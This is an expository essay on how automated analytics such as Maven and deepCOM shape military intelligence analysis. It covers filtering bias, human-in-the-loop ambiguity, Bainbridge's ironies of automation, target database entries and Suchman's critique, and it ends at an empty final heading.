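# Automated analytics and analyst judgement in military intelligence

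## What military intelligence analysts do and which steps software now performs

Military intelligence is the work of finding out about an adversary and its surroundings so that commanders and officials can decide what to do. Analysts turn the collected information into assessments for them. Armed forces now equip analysts with automated analytics, software that searches, filters, classifies, links or summarises intelligence data with little step-by-step direction.

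A hypothetical but ordinary task shows where the software fits. An army keeps a target database, the authoritative record of the places and objects its forces may attack and the function of each. An entry several years old lists one building as a barracks. A commander planning an operation wants to know whether soldiers still live there, because they may have moved out and a clinic may have moved in.

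### One question, followed through the intelligence cycle

Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle but divide it differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013) has six parts: planning what to find out, collecting it, processing what comes in, analysing it, delivering the result to its users, and evaluating how well the whole effort works. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still described the American process as six categories. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* has four steps and includes analysis in processing, so a British officer who says that software has taken over some "processing" may mean more than an American who says the same. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) has five steps: direction, collection, processing,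 analysis and dissemination. It presents this sequence as an ideal, since real work constantly returns to earlier steps.

The first step is direction, in which the commander states a need and the staff break it into smaller questions that someone can answer. In the Joint Chiefs' example, "Will the enemy attack within the next 72 hours?" becomes questions about where a certain armoured division is and whether its artillery has moved forward. For the barracks, the staff might ask whether military vehicles park in the yard, whether people in uniform come and go, and whether a new sign hangs over the gate. They will ask about the sign only if someone has already wondered whether the building has changed hands. The staff then check the information they already hold and request new collection only if they cannot find the answer there, so an old entry that looks like an answer can prevent a new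 search.

Collection is the gathering itself, and the Joint Chiefs sort it by kind of source:

- Geospatial intelligence comes from satellite, aircraft and drone images and from maps. Infrared sensors register heat, so they can show that a building is in use at night.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and from other emissions such as radar.
- Human intelligence comes from people, among them agents, prisoners, refugees and friendly patrols.
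- Open-source intelligence comes from anything a member of the public can lawfully obtain.
- Measurement and signature intelligence comes from physical traces such as vibration, gas samples or radiation.
- Technical intelligence comes from captured or purchased foreign equipment.

Each kind of source has its own weaknesses. A heat image can show that someone is in a building but not who it is. A refugee may report that the soldiers left, but she may have fled before they came back. A local news item about a new clinic may be false, since adversaries plant material in public sources. Collection managers therefore use one kind of source to direct another. They can use an intercept to decide where to point a satellite, or a change in an image to decide which transmitter to listen to.

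Next, processing turns raw material into something a person can use. Specialists and machines translate documents, decrypt signals and take a first look at images. In the Joint Chiefs' radar example, a system compares the frequency, pulse rate and bandwidth of an intercepted signal with those of known radars, and the analyst gets the match instead of a mass of measurements. The match is pre-processed data, meaning information that a person or machine has selected, labelled, merged or summarised before the analyst sees it. Pre-processing is much older than current AI, and an analyst could hardly work without it.

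Most collectors and processors specialise in one kind of source, while all-source analysts combine the different kinds. They move back and forth between finding information and revising their explanation of it, which researchers call the sensemaking loop. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the Prime Minister, compares the job to a jigsaw in which analysis finds and fits the pieces, and assessment gives an understanding of the whole picture even when pieces are missing. Analysts will nearly always lack some information about the barracks.

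In the last step, dissemination, the analyst writes a report, briefs the commander or corrects the database entry, and the commander's reaction prompts the next round of questions. But American doctrine has never required every item to go through every step. The Joint Chiefs allow steps to be skipped when time is short, and they want significant unanalysed information to reach the commander and the all-source analyst at the same time.

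### Findings, judgements and two kinds of uncertainty

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts at American intelligence agencies to distinguish between underlying information, assumptions and judgements in their analysis. "Images from three mornings show lorries in the yard" is underlying information, or a finding. "Only the army would park lorries there" is an assumption. "The building is still a barracks" is a judgement based on both. If the assumption is critical to the argument, the analyst must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

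Analysts must also say how likely a judgement is to be true, which they do with set phrases tied to probability ranges. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) favours words because most judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The British and American scales are similar but not identical.

| ODNI phrase | Range | UK government phrase | Approximate range |
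|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

An American analyst would describe a 42% chance that the barracks is now a clinic as "unlikely", while a British analyst would describe it as a "realistic possibility". A commander could easily act differently on the two phrases.

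Confidence is separate from probability and depends on how good the information is, how rigorously the analyst has worked through it, and how fast the situation is changing. Anyone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the probability of heads is 50%. An analyst might judge that soldiers are "likely" still in the barracks but have low confidence in that estimate, because it rests entirely on one satellite's passes and a single new report could overturn it. British assessors rate confidence as high, moderate or low. According to Nitzl and colleagues, NATO's rules use three levels of confidence alongside a five-point scale of probability.

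ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made the same mistake in a chart in their 2013 manual, which lists "likely" under moderate confidence and "almost certainly" under high confidence. An analyst who followed that chart could not write that she is highly confident the odds are only slightly better than even.

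### More material than people can look at

The agencies say they buy the software because of the volume of data they receive. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, says it receives more information each day than its analysts can effectively process. Commercial companies supply the American imagery agencies with 50,000 raw optical images a week, according to Defense Daily's *10,000 “Operationally Relevant” Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA Per Week*, and NGA's analysts use the 10,000 that count as operationally relevant. These figures exclude images from the government's own satellites and all drone video.

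The software has also added to the flow of data. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, describes using AI to sort "the millions of detectors we get a day". He presumably meant detections, the marks software puts on images where it has found an object. If so, analysts now need AI to sort through detections that software produced.

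Whitworth also said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 percent more sensor imagery in a year, as Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reported. The figure comes from the head of the agency that runs the system, and it measures how much imagery analysts sorted, not how accurately they judged it.

### What the tools do

Search is the most familiar function. An ordinary keyword search ranks documents by how often the search terms occur in them, so the analyst has to reduce a question to a few words and guess which words the writer used. A search for "barracks" can miss an article about a clinic opening in "former army housing". Semantic search compares the meaning of a whole question with the meaning of stored passages, usually by turning both into lists of numbers and finding the closest matches. Nitzl and colleagues describe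 a German demonstrator called deepCOM that does this with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It gave consistent answers to two questions about an American strike on a Syrian airfield, although the questions differed in wording and in how they spelled the airfield's name. It also cites its source texts, but Nitzl and colleagues caution that the model can still produce made-up information even when it gives references.

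Entity extraction finds times and the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and labels each by type. In deepCOM the labelled words are coloured, so the reader's eye goes to them first. The labelling is mostly right, but the software sometimes miscategorises rare names, which obscure buildings in provincial towns are likely to have.

Display software uses the extracted names to build maps and charts. A map tool matches each place name to coordinates and plots the reports that mention it, and a heat map shades the areas where reports cluster. Link charts show people, units and places as points, with a line between any two that a record connects. Combining interactive displays like these with computation is called visual analytics. The displays help an analyst notice that four reports from different months concern the same street. They also reproduce any errors from the extraction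 step, and an analyst can't tell from the chart alone which lines are mistaken.

Object detection does for images what entity extraction does for text. A program trained on many labelled pictures marks the parts of a new picture that resemble a known type of object, such as a lorry or an aircraft. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's own system locates objects faster and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity. Detectors usually give each mark a score for how well that patch of the image matches a category such as "lorry". This score is easily mistaken for the probability that the building is a barracks, or for the analyst's confidence in that judgement.

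Software also summarises the remaining text. In deepCOM, a language model cuts each paragraph to one sentence, which leaves a third to a half of the original length. Nitzl and colleagues found that with other settings, the model added too much general knowledge from its training data. This is a problem in intelligence work because the analyst needs to know what the report claims, and added material would appear to come from it.

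According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the US National Security Agency has software that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can focus on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts.

Drafting is the newest function and the least publicly documented. A language model drafts by predicting, a piece at a time, text that fits the instructions and material it has received. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) described a future in which an analyst chooses a working hypothesis and a machine writes up the report for her to review. According to the Cipher Brief piece, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects such help within a few years. The CIA already has a system, OSIRIS, that summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions about it.

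These functions increasingly come in one package, such as the US military's Maven, which had 20,000 active users according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). Most of them belong to processing, but search results, displays and summaries extend well into analysis because they determine what the analyst reads first. Symon and Tarapore (2015), in *Defense Intelligence Analysis in the Age of Big Data*, expected such tools to help most with who, what, where and when, and much less with why and how. Their example was the fighting in Ukraine and Iraq in 2014, where social media could reveal the irregular forces' locations and equipment but little about their intentions. The barracks question is mostly a "what", so it suits the software well, but Symon and Tarapore argue that an expert still has to frame the question and check the data for deception.

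### Terms for what can go wrong

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse, or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it. An imagery analyst who sees only pictures that software has already marked may slowly lose the ability to tell a barracks from a school by the layout of the yard, and a recruit who starts on marked pictures may never learn to do it.

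Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to look further because of it, when other evidence should have prevailed. It can affect analysts whose skills are intact. For example, an analyst shows automation bias if software labels a building "barracks" and the analyst therefore doesn't check the local newspaper, which reported that the building was a clinic. Trusting the software is not automation bias when the rest of the evidence supports its output.

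In a bypass, machine output reaches a decision-maker without an analyst's judgement on it. The term is narrower than the shortcuts in the Joint Chiefs' manual, where people may well have handled the information that skips a step. Freedberg (2025), writing in Breaking Defense, reported that NGA now puts a standard border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around some of its products. Whitworth explained that the border is there so that commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President know that what they are looking at "has not been touched by human hands". Such products therefore reach the most senior decision-makers. Readers also create pressure for bypass. Symon and Tarapore warned in 2015 that customers would always want to interpret raw data themselves, and would sideline analysts who could not deliver quickly.

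A workaround is an analyst's use of another tool or method in place of the official one. She might keep her own spreadsheet of buildings because the official search returns too much, or telephone a colleague who once served in the district. Counting workarounds together with bypass would be misleading, because a workaround replaces only the approved software and still relies on the analyst's judgement, while bypass keeps the software and removes the analyst.

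One drawback of a workaround is that the telephone call may leave no record. The record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it is called its provenance. *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, a UK government document, lists recording sources clearly enough for an effective audit as one of the skills analysts need. For the old database entry, good provenance would show who first wrote the word "barracks", in what year and from which images, and whether anyone has looked since.

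## Theories of how automation moves control away from the analyst

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center, published the best-known version of the sensemaking loop in 2005. They were looking for points where new technology could help intelligence analysts. At those points, software can also take over choices that analysts used to make.

Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, presents the model as only an approximate flow of data that he and his colleagues had seen across several analysts. His report includes interviews with ten military analysts, and the interviewers warned against generalising from one type of analyst or task to the rest.

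### The loop from source to briefing

The analyst begins with outside sources such as incoming messages, databases and newspapers. She searches and filters them, and puts whatever might be useful into a store that Pirolli and Card call the shoebox. She copies the relevant passages from the shoebox into an evidence file, which may be an ordinary word-processor document. She then arranges the evidence in a schema, a form she can work with, such as a timeline, a table or a picture in her head. The schema helps her develop hypotheses, and she presents her conclusion in a briefing or report.

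For the old barracks entry, the shoebox might hold every report that mentions the street. The evidence file would hold the lines in those reports about lorries, uniforms and the sign over the gate. The schema would be a timeline of those sightings, the hypothesis would be "the soldiers left in the spring", and the product would be the corrected database entry.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, a 2005 research plan for analysts' software, groups these steps into two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst gathers and processes material until she has a schema. In the sensemaking loop, she works from the schema to the finished product. She often returns to earlier steps. For example, if her timeline has a gap in March, she looks for reports from that month, and when she forms a new hypothesis, she rereads evidence that she had thought unimportant.

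*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defines sensemaking as searching for a representation and fitting data into it. Items that don't fit, called "residue", prompt the person to change the representation. Suppose an analyst keeps a table with columns for soldiers, vehicles and weapons. A report of women arriving with infants every Tuesday doesn't fit any column, so she has to ask whether she has the right table. If software fills in the table and discards whatever doesn't fit, nothing prompts her to question the table.

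At least six choices along the route can pass to software:

| Choice | Where it falls in the loop | What software may do | How the barracks question could suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Sources to shoebox | Rewrite or expand the analyst's search terms | The new terms are all military, so "former army housing" doesn't match |
| Ranking | Sources to shoebox | Put the closest matches first | Reports about soldiers fill the first page |
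| Cut-off | Sources to shoebox | Drop everything below a set score or position | The clinic's opening is result 51 in a list of 50 |
| Grouping | Evidence file to schema | Merge reports that seem to concern one place | The clinic becomes a separate building next door |
| Layout | Schema | Open the evidence as a map, a timeline or a link chart | A map hides the fact that every sighting of soldiers is over a year old |
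| Summary | Any step up to the report | Shorten the text | The one contrary sentence disappears |

The analyst can regain control over some of these choices more easily than others. She can scroll past the first page of a ranking or switch from the map to the timeline, but she cannot scroll to items that a cut-off has removed.

Even when an analyst can overrule the software, doing so takes time. Pirolli and Card's theory of information foraging assumes that people try to gain as much information as they can for the resources they spend, usually time. If a summary takes one minute to read and the original reports take an hour, an analyst with a deadline will mostly read the summary. On this theory, control can move to the software even if her formal authority stays the same.

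*The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (2018) points out that the loop offers little explanation of how people reason their way to a hypothesis. The loop can show which choices have passed to software, but it can't predict how far the analyst's conclusion will shift as a result.

### A filter that passes 85 reports out of 100

A filter can perform well overall and still distort the evidence. Suppose that 100 reports bear on whether soldiers live in the barracks. Ninety fit the prevailing view that they do, and ten contradict it. If the filter finds 90% of the reports that fit and 40% of those that contradict, 81 fitting reports and 4 contradicting ones remain.

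The filter's recall, the share of relevant reports that it finds, is 85% overall, but it is 90% for fitting reports and only 40% for contradicting ones. Out of 100 relevant reports, it finds 81 of the 90 that fit and 4 of the 10 that contradict, so the contradicting share falls from 10% to 4.7%. The odds of fitting to contradicting reports rise from 9:1 to about 20:1, because the filter multiplies them by the ratio of its two recall rates, 0.9 divided by 0.4.

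This can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers might train the filter on reports that earlier analysts marked as useful when everyone believed the building was a barracks. Reports about soldiers would then resemble the training examples more closely than reports about vaccinations would.

The analyst could notice the four contradicting reports and read them closely. She could also notice that a newspaper article was missing if a colleague had told her about it. But she could not tell from the results alone that six contradicting reports were missing, because the results do not show what the filter left out. She could not tell from the recall figure either, because a filter that found 85% of each kind of report would have the same overall recall and leave the contradicting share at 10%.

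The rejected reports would be much more revealing. Of the 15 relevant reports that the filter dropped, nine fit the prevailing view and six (40%) contradict it. An analyst who read those 15 would see the problem at once, but she could read them only if the system kept its rejects, and she would have to pick them out from the irrelevant material that the filter had rightly removed.

Further processing can compound the loss. If a summarising tool then kept each kind of report at the same rate as the filter did, about 73 fitting reports and one or two contradicting ones would remain, making the contradicting share about 2%.

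How much harm this does depends on how the analyst uses the reports. If she counts them, or looks at a heat map of the counts, the prevailing view will seem about twice as dominant as it should. If she weighs them one by one, a single dated photograph of the clinic's opening could outweigh all 81 reports on the other side, and she would be misled only if that photograph was among the six she never received.

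### A human decision after automated stages

Armed forces often describe their systems by pointing out that a person makes the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give a way to find out how much that description leaves out. An earlier and widely used scale had placed each system on a single line of ten levels between human and machine control. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions that a machine can perform, and each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic:

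- acquiring information
- analysing it
- selecting a decision or action
- carrying out the action

A system might schedule satellite images of the barracks, discard cloudy ones, detect vehicles and label the building, all without human help. An officer then decides whether the building stays in the target database, and a clerk types in the change. Because these last two steps are entirely manual, the system's owner can truthfully say that a human decides. But the collection and analysis are almost fully automatic, and they produced everything the officer has in front of her. She can reject the label, but she needs a reason to do so. If the only evidence of a clinic was in a newspaper that the system never searched, being able to reject the label doesn't help her find it.

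This matters more for analysts than for commanders. Pirolli's interviewers had planned to ask analysts about decisions, but had to rewrite their questions because making decisions was not a typical part of the job. Analysts' work consists almost entirely of acquiring and analysing information, so an army could automate most of it without automating any more of the commander's decision. The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which human is involved, and in which of the four functions.

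A high degree of automation is not necessarily a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues offer their model to help designers choose a degree of automation for each function based on its consequences for human performance, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and that it can create new demands for coordination. An analyst who no longer looks for vehicles herself may have to learn which kinds the detector tends to miss, and who to tell when it misses one.

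The four functions, like the steps of the intelligence cycle, are more orderly than real work, and an error in a later function can affect an earlier one. If software wrongly labels the building "barracks" with a high score, the scheduling software may give it a low priority for new images, making the error less likely to be corrected.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the analyst who reviews exceptions

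In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examines what happens to the people who remain after automation. She writes mainly about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

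Both jobs require abilities that automation tends to weaken. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average despite having had less practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

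Operators also keep an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who suddenly takes over has to act without it.

The owner installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. That person can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and asks on what basis the person can judge the results if the owner automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate.

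Suppose that software reviews the entire target database. It confirms the entries on which its sources agree and sends an analyst only the exceptions, where sources conflict or scores are low. The analyst can then concentrate on the doubtful entries, but she never sees the wrong entries that the software scores highly. If every source still lists the clinic under its old label, "barracks", the software confirms the entry and doesn't send it to her.

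Because the software handles the ordinary yards, a recruit who starts in this job might become skilled at settling disputes between sources without ever learning what an undisputed case looks like. The job also doesn't give the analyst a running picture of the district, since the exceptions come from many different areas.

Bainbridge also warned that automation can "camouflage" problems. A control system can compensate for a developing fault until the fault is too large to contain, and a display that suits normal conditions can hide abnormal ones. Software would similarly hide the first mention of a clinic if it treated the mention as a mistyped address and corrected it. Bainbridge wondered, while acknowledging that this was speculation, whether operators would learn less from displays so clear that they required no thought. If so, analysts might learn less from a very clear link chart.

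Some of Bainbridge's argument applies poorly to an analyst working through a steady queue of disputed buildings. She cites research showing that people can't sustain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but this analyst always has cases to review. She also allows that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of experience, which suggests that a busy reviewer of exceptions would keep some skills. The danger should be greatest where the software refers few cases to the analyst. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

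Analysts often have more time than a plant operator in an emergency, and Lisanne Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But plant operators working by hand often see the effect of an action within seconds and can correct their own mistakes, while an analyst may wait years to learn whether a judgement about what was in a building was right, if ever.

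Bainbridge's argument has held up well in other fields. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three domains and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### The case for the tools

No analyst reads everything attentively, although the comparison with software has so far assumed one who does. When there are more reports than an analyst has time to read, she has to leave most of them unread, and she makes her own mistakes in choosing which to read.

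Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. An analyst who opens an entry marked "barracks" may adjust her view too little as new reports come in. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to give that evidence too much weight. This bias could lead her to search for soldiers and stop once she finds some. Pirolli (2018) listed both among the biases that a computer simulation of analysts was meant to reproduce.

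Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) is the standard work on how cognitive biases and the limits of perception and memory constrain analysis. Heuer also proposed methods to compensate for them. In his analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists the possible explanations along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, then tries to disprove each explanation. For example, if a building could be a barracks or a clinic, lorries in the yard do little to separate the two, since a clinic might be taking delivery of beds, but a queue of patients at the gate separates them much better.

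Pirolli writes that Cheikes and colleagues tested a paper version of Heuer's method in 2004 and found confirmation bias in every participant, although those who used the method distorted the evidence less.

Heuer also wrote that he could cope with the volume and complexity of his material only by using external memory aids. *Illuminating the Path*, a plan from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, took up this idea and argued for visual analytics as such an aid. The US Department of Homeland Security had commissioned the plan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The plan's panel, which included researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories, thought that the country's ability to collect information was growing faster than its ability to analyse it. Their definition of visual analytics included helping people "detect the expected and discover the unexpected".

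They had specific mechanisms in mind. A screen can hold more than a person's working memory. People see some features of a picture all at once but have to read text in sequence. Arranging items by time or place can make a pattern obvious, and an interactive display lets the analyst rearrange the material to test an idea. Suppose that the ten contradicting reports in the invented example all date from the last three months. An analyst who reads 100 reports one after another might dismiss each of the ten as an oddity. On a timeline with a different colour for each kind of report, she would probably see straight away that the building had changed hands.

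The panel also wanted software to counter the analyst's attachment to her favourite explanation. The software would keep rival hypotheses in view, show how reliable the data are, and keep links to the originals. It would also support what the plan calls controlled broadening checks, in which the analyst looks at the wider context and at data that don't fit. Designers still build software for this purpose. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) describes a system in which analysts write down their claims and alternative explanations alongside the evidence, so that they can return to them and spot contradictions.

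This is a serious answer to the worry about filters, as a second set of invented figures shows. Suppose that without the filter the analyst has time to find and read only 40 of the 100 relevant reports. She looks first where she expects to find soldiers, and finds 38 reports that fit the prevailing view and 2 that contradict it. Contradicting reports make up 5% of what she reads, almost the same as the filter's 4.7%, but the filter would have given her twice as many of them. The filter is therefore worse than a perfect reader but better than the analyst working without it.

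That answer is open to two objections. First, analysts have different blind spots, so a colleague may find what one of them missed, but a filter that everyone uses leaves the same gap in everyone's evidence. Second, *Illuminating the Path* itself expected software agents to take over some of the filtering and interpretation "and even reasoning", and it listed selective omission among the ways visual displays help people think. Its case therefore depends on omitting the right things and on analysts being able to get them back. The panel had no results to prove that this would happen, and it complained that developers too often deployed technology without evaluating it in the context of its intended use.

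### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories imply different predictions about what researchers will find when they watch analysts at work. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote their framework for designers, so the prediction in their row of the table is an inference from it.

| Theory | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking loop and its costs | A change in ranking, cut-off or layout changes which evidence analysts use, even when they can still open every source | Analysts use the same evidence whatever the settings |
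| Stages and degrees of automation, from Parasuraman and colleagues | Human approval at the end catches few of the errors that arise while machines acquire and analyse information | People who only approve results catch those errors as often as people who do the earlier work themselves |
| Ironies of automation, from Bainbridge | Analysts who review only exceptions lose skill, or never acquire it, and miss failures that raise no alert | After a long period they work unaided as well as colleagues who do the whole task |
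| Heuer's biases and the case for visual analytics | Analysts with good tools examine more contrary evidence and more explanations than analysts without them | The tools save time, but the extra material mostly supports what the analyst already believed |

Several of these predictions could hold at once. A tool might widen what an experienced analyst examines this year and leave her successor less able to work without it in ten years. A short experiment can test the effect of a ranking or a display, but it can hardly test Bainbridge's claim about later generations. Researchers also need to count the contradicting reports separately, because a study that counts only how many relevant reports people find would give both the skewed filter and the even one a score of 85%.

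## The critique of pre-processed intelligence data

Someone has to decide what each report is about before researchers can count the contradicting reports that reach an analyst. Some critics of military data platforms start with this sorting. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, a prominent critic, works in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technical knowledge comes about. These critics argue that military data already contain many judgements, which later users take for facts.

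### From the sensor to the map

Suppose a satellite photographs the old barracks at ten in the morning, when three vehicles are in the yard. A collection manager has already chosen the building, the hour and the sensor. The picture therefore leaves out whatever happens indoors or at night, and no later step can recover it from the image.

Detection software then marks only the patches of the picture that score above a threshold. The engineers who set the threshold had to compromise, since a low one produces false marks and a high one misses real vehicles. Here the software marks two vehicles but not the third, which is half under a tree.

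The software then labels each marked vehicle, but it can choose only from its list of labels. Maven began in 2017 with the labelling of drone video. Suchman reports in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) that people sorted 150,000 images by hand into 38 categories to train it. The Defense Department disclosed little about the categories beyond their number. If a list had "lorry" but no "ambulance", the software would label the clinic's ambulance a lorry or ignore it. The training footage was also selective. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said his staff first had to clean up the video to find "the juicy parts where there's activity".

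The software might score one vehicle 0.6 for "lorry" and 0.3 for "minibus". If it reports only "lorry", the analyst gets no hint that the vehicle might be a minibus carrying patients. Even if it also reports the 0.6, she doesn't know how reliable the scores are for vehicles unlike those in the training pictures.

Other software decides whether the two vehicles belong with last month's intercept and an existing database entry. It might join everything within 50 metres, so that a lorry delivering to the shop next door is counted as evidence about the barracks. If the merged record keeps only one position, the analyst can't see how doubtful the match was. The database entry then needs a code for the building's function, and whoever assigns it must choose a main purpose even if the use is mixed or changing.

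The map shows all of this as one military symbol, which hides the age of the evidence unless the designers made symbols fade with age. The analyst can open the original picture and spot the third vehicle, but with 400 symbols on the screen, she will check very few of the pictures.

### What a target database entry contains

*Target Development Standards* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016) sets out the format for recording facilities in the Modernized Integrated Database, then the American national repository for finished intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) define a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that forces consider for possible engagement or other action. A building's entry therefore depends heavily on what the building is for.

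| Part of the entry | What it held under the 2016 standards | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A "basic encyclopedia" number plus a suffix | One large site may have several entries |
| Function | A category code for the main purpose | Secondary uses appear only in a separate text |
| Date of last information | The date on which someone created or revised the remark | It looks like the date of the evidence |
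| Responsible producer | The office with authority to create, change or delete the record | An error stays until that office acts |
| Confidence | A level the analyst selects by hand, or "Truth Cannot Be Judged" by default | The phrase may reflect a judgement or a skipped menu |
| Collateral damage considerations | Known risks to people and places nearby, or a note that no agency submitted any | "None submitted" looks like "none exist" |

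An analyst who learned about the clinic could not overwrite "barracks" unless her account had the responsible producer's permissions. Otherwise, she had to send a data change request. This protected the record from careless edits, but it could also prevent analysts who knew about an error from correcting it themselves.

A remark's date can be years later than the newest photograph, because someone who rewords a remark gives it that day's date. In the standards' fictional sample entry for a communications relay station, most remarks are dated April 2012, but NGA's reviewer comments on a graphic from July 2008, saying that its "Unidentified Area" should read "Recreation Area" and count as a collateral damage consideration. Two remarks in the entry follow the prescribed format but give different locations for the station, one 37 kilometres west-northwest of Main City and the other 32.7 kilometres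 to the north-northeast. This is probably a drafting slip and does not prove anything about real entries.

A label can also determine how much checking follows. The standards exempted military units, personnel and equipment from the intelligence agencies' review if their function was clearly military. A barracks is a facility, so it would still have needed the review.

Recent critics think such systems encourage attack. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, argues that datafication, the conversion of life into data for analysis, is biased towards action and relies on past data taken out of context. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that precision weapons and drones have brought whole organisational structures devoted to finding targets.

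The 2016 format partly supports this criticism. Before the agencies reviewed a facility, its folder had to state what an attack would achieve, whereas the "What We Don't Know" remark was optional. But the folder also counted as incomplete without statements about collateral damage and the intelligence that would be lost in an attack, though "none identified at this time" was enough.

### Categories that arrive ready-made

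Suchman argues that claims about military precision confuse hitting the designated target with having designated the right one. A missile can hit the chosen coordinates every time without anyone knowing whether the building there is a barracks. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The count lists 52 as high-value targets, 724 as children or other civilians, and 2,565, about 77%, as "other".

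Because so many of the dead are unidentified, the count can't establish how often the strikes hit the wrong people. It also gives little support to the 2012 suggestion by John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, that no weapon had ever distinguished better between terrorists and civilians. All of these strikes came before Maven, so its automated labelling can't have caused any errors in them.

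Suchman's other main argument is that such systems take their categories for granted, as if "militant" were a fixed kind of person whom better sensors could find. In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman (2022) cites a 2012 *New York Times* report that the Obama administration, when counting casualties, in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Software trained on such records would learn to associate men near a strike with militants, and more records like these would strengthen that association.

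The argument is much weaker for physical facts. Whether soldiers sleep in a building doesn't depend on what anyone calls it, and someone could check by visiting. Suchman mainly doubts categories of people, such as "Islamic State militants", where membership can depend on who defines the category.

People also rely on ready-made categories without software. In 2009 a NATO airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed more than 100 people who had gathered around two stolen fuel trucks. Loyalties in the area shifted often, but according to research that Suchman cites, written reports attributed attacks to "insurgents" or "Taliban" because those were the official terms. The controller directing the aircraft told the pilots that intelligence showed everyone there was hostile, although the pilots kept questioning this.

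The criticism applies to all intelligence, but automation makes it harder to report details that don't fit a preset category. A human reporter can write that a man was armed because he was guarding his cousin's shop, while a detector with a fixed list of categories cannot record the reason.

### More data as the remedy

Suchman also argues that armed forces mistake signals for information. When an operation goes wrong, they blame a lack of data or poor connections between systems, so they add sensors and software, which produce more material to interpret. Robert Work, who founded Maven as Deputy Secretary of Defense, later said the aim was for the commander's perceived reality to match "actual reality". He expected AI to be right more often than people facing a "tsunami of data". The essay *Kill Chain* connects Maven to Work's broader goal of making decisions faster than China and Russia.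 Suchman objects that speed then substitutes for validity.

Work replied to critics of automation by recalling a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan, in which misidentification accounted for half the cases where a non-combatant or restricted site was hit. Humans had made all of those mistakes. He called the idea that AI would do better a hypothesis "to be proven", and Suchman is right that he had no evidence for it. But her conclusion that no technological solution exists also goes beyond her evidence, because her cases show people misidentifying targets and don't compare people with software.

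Suchman prefers investigative journalism and research on the ground, which would also produce more data, though of a different kind. Her argument is most convincing as a warning against collecting more of the same kind. A thousandth picture of a building's roof would add very little to what an analyst knows about the people inside, while one visit might establish who they are.

### Whether any data are raw

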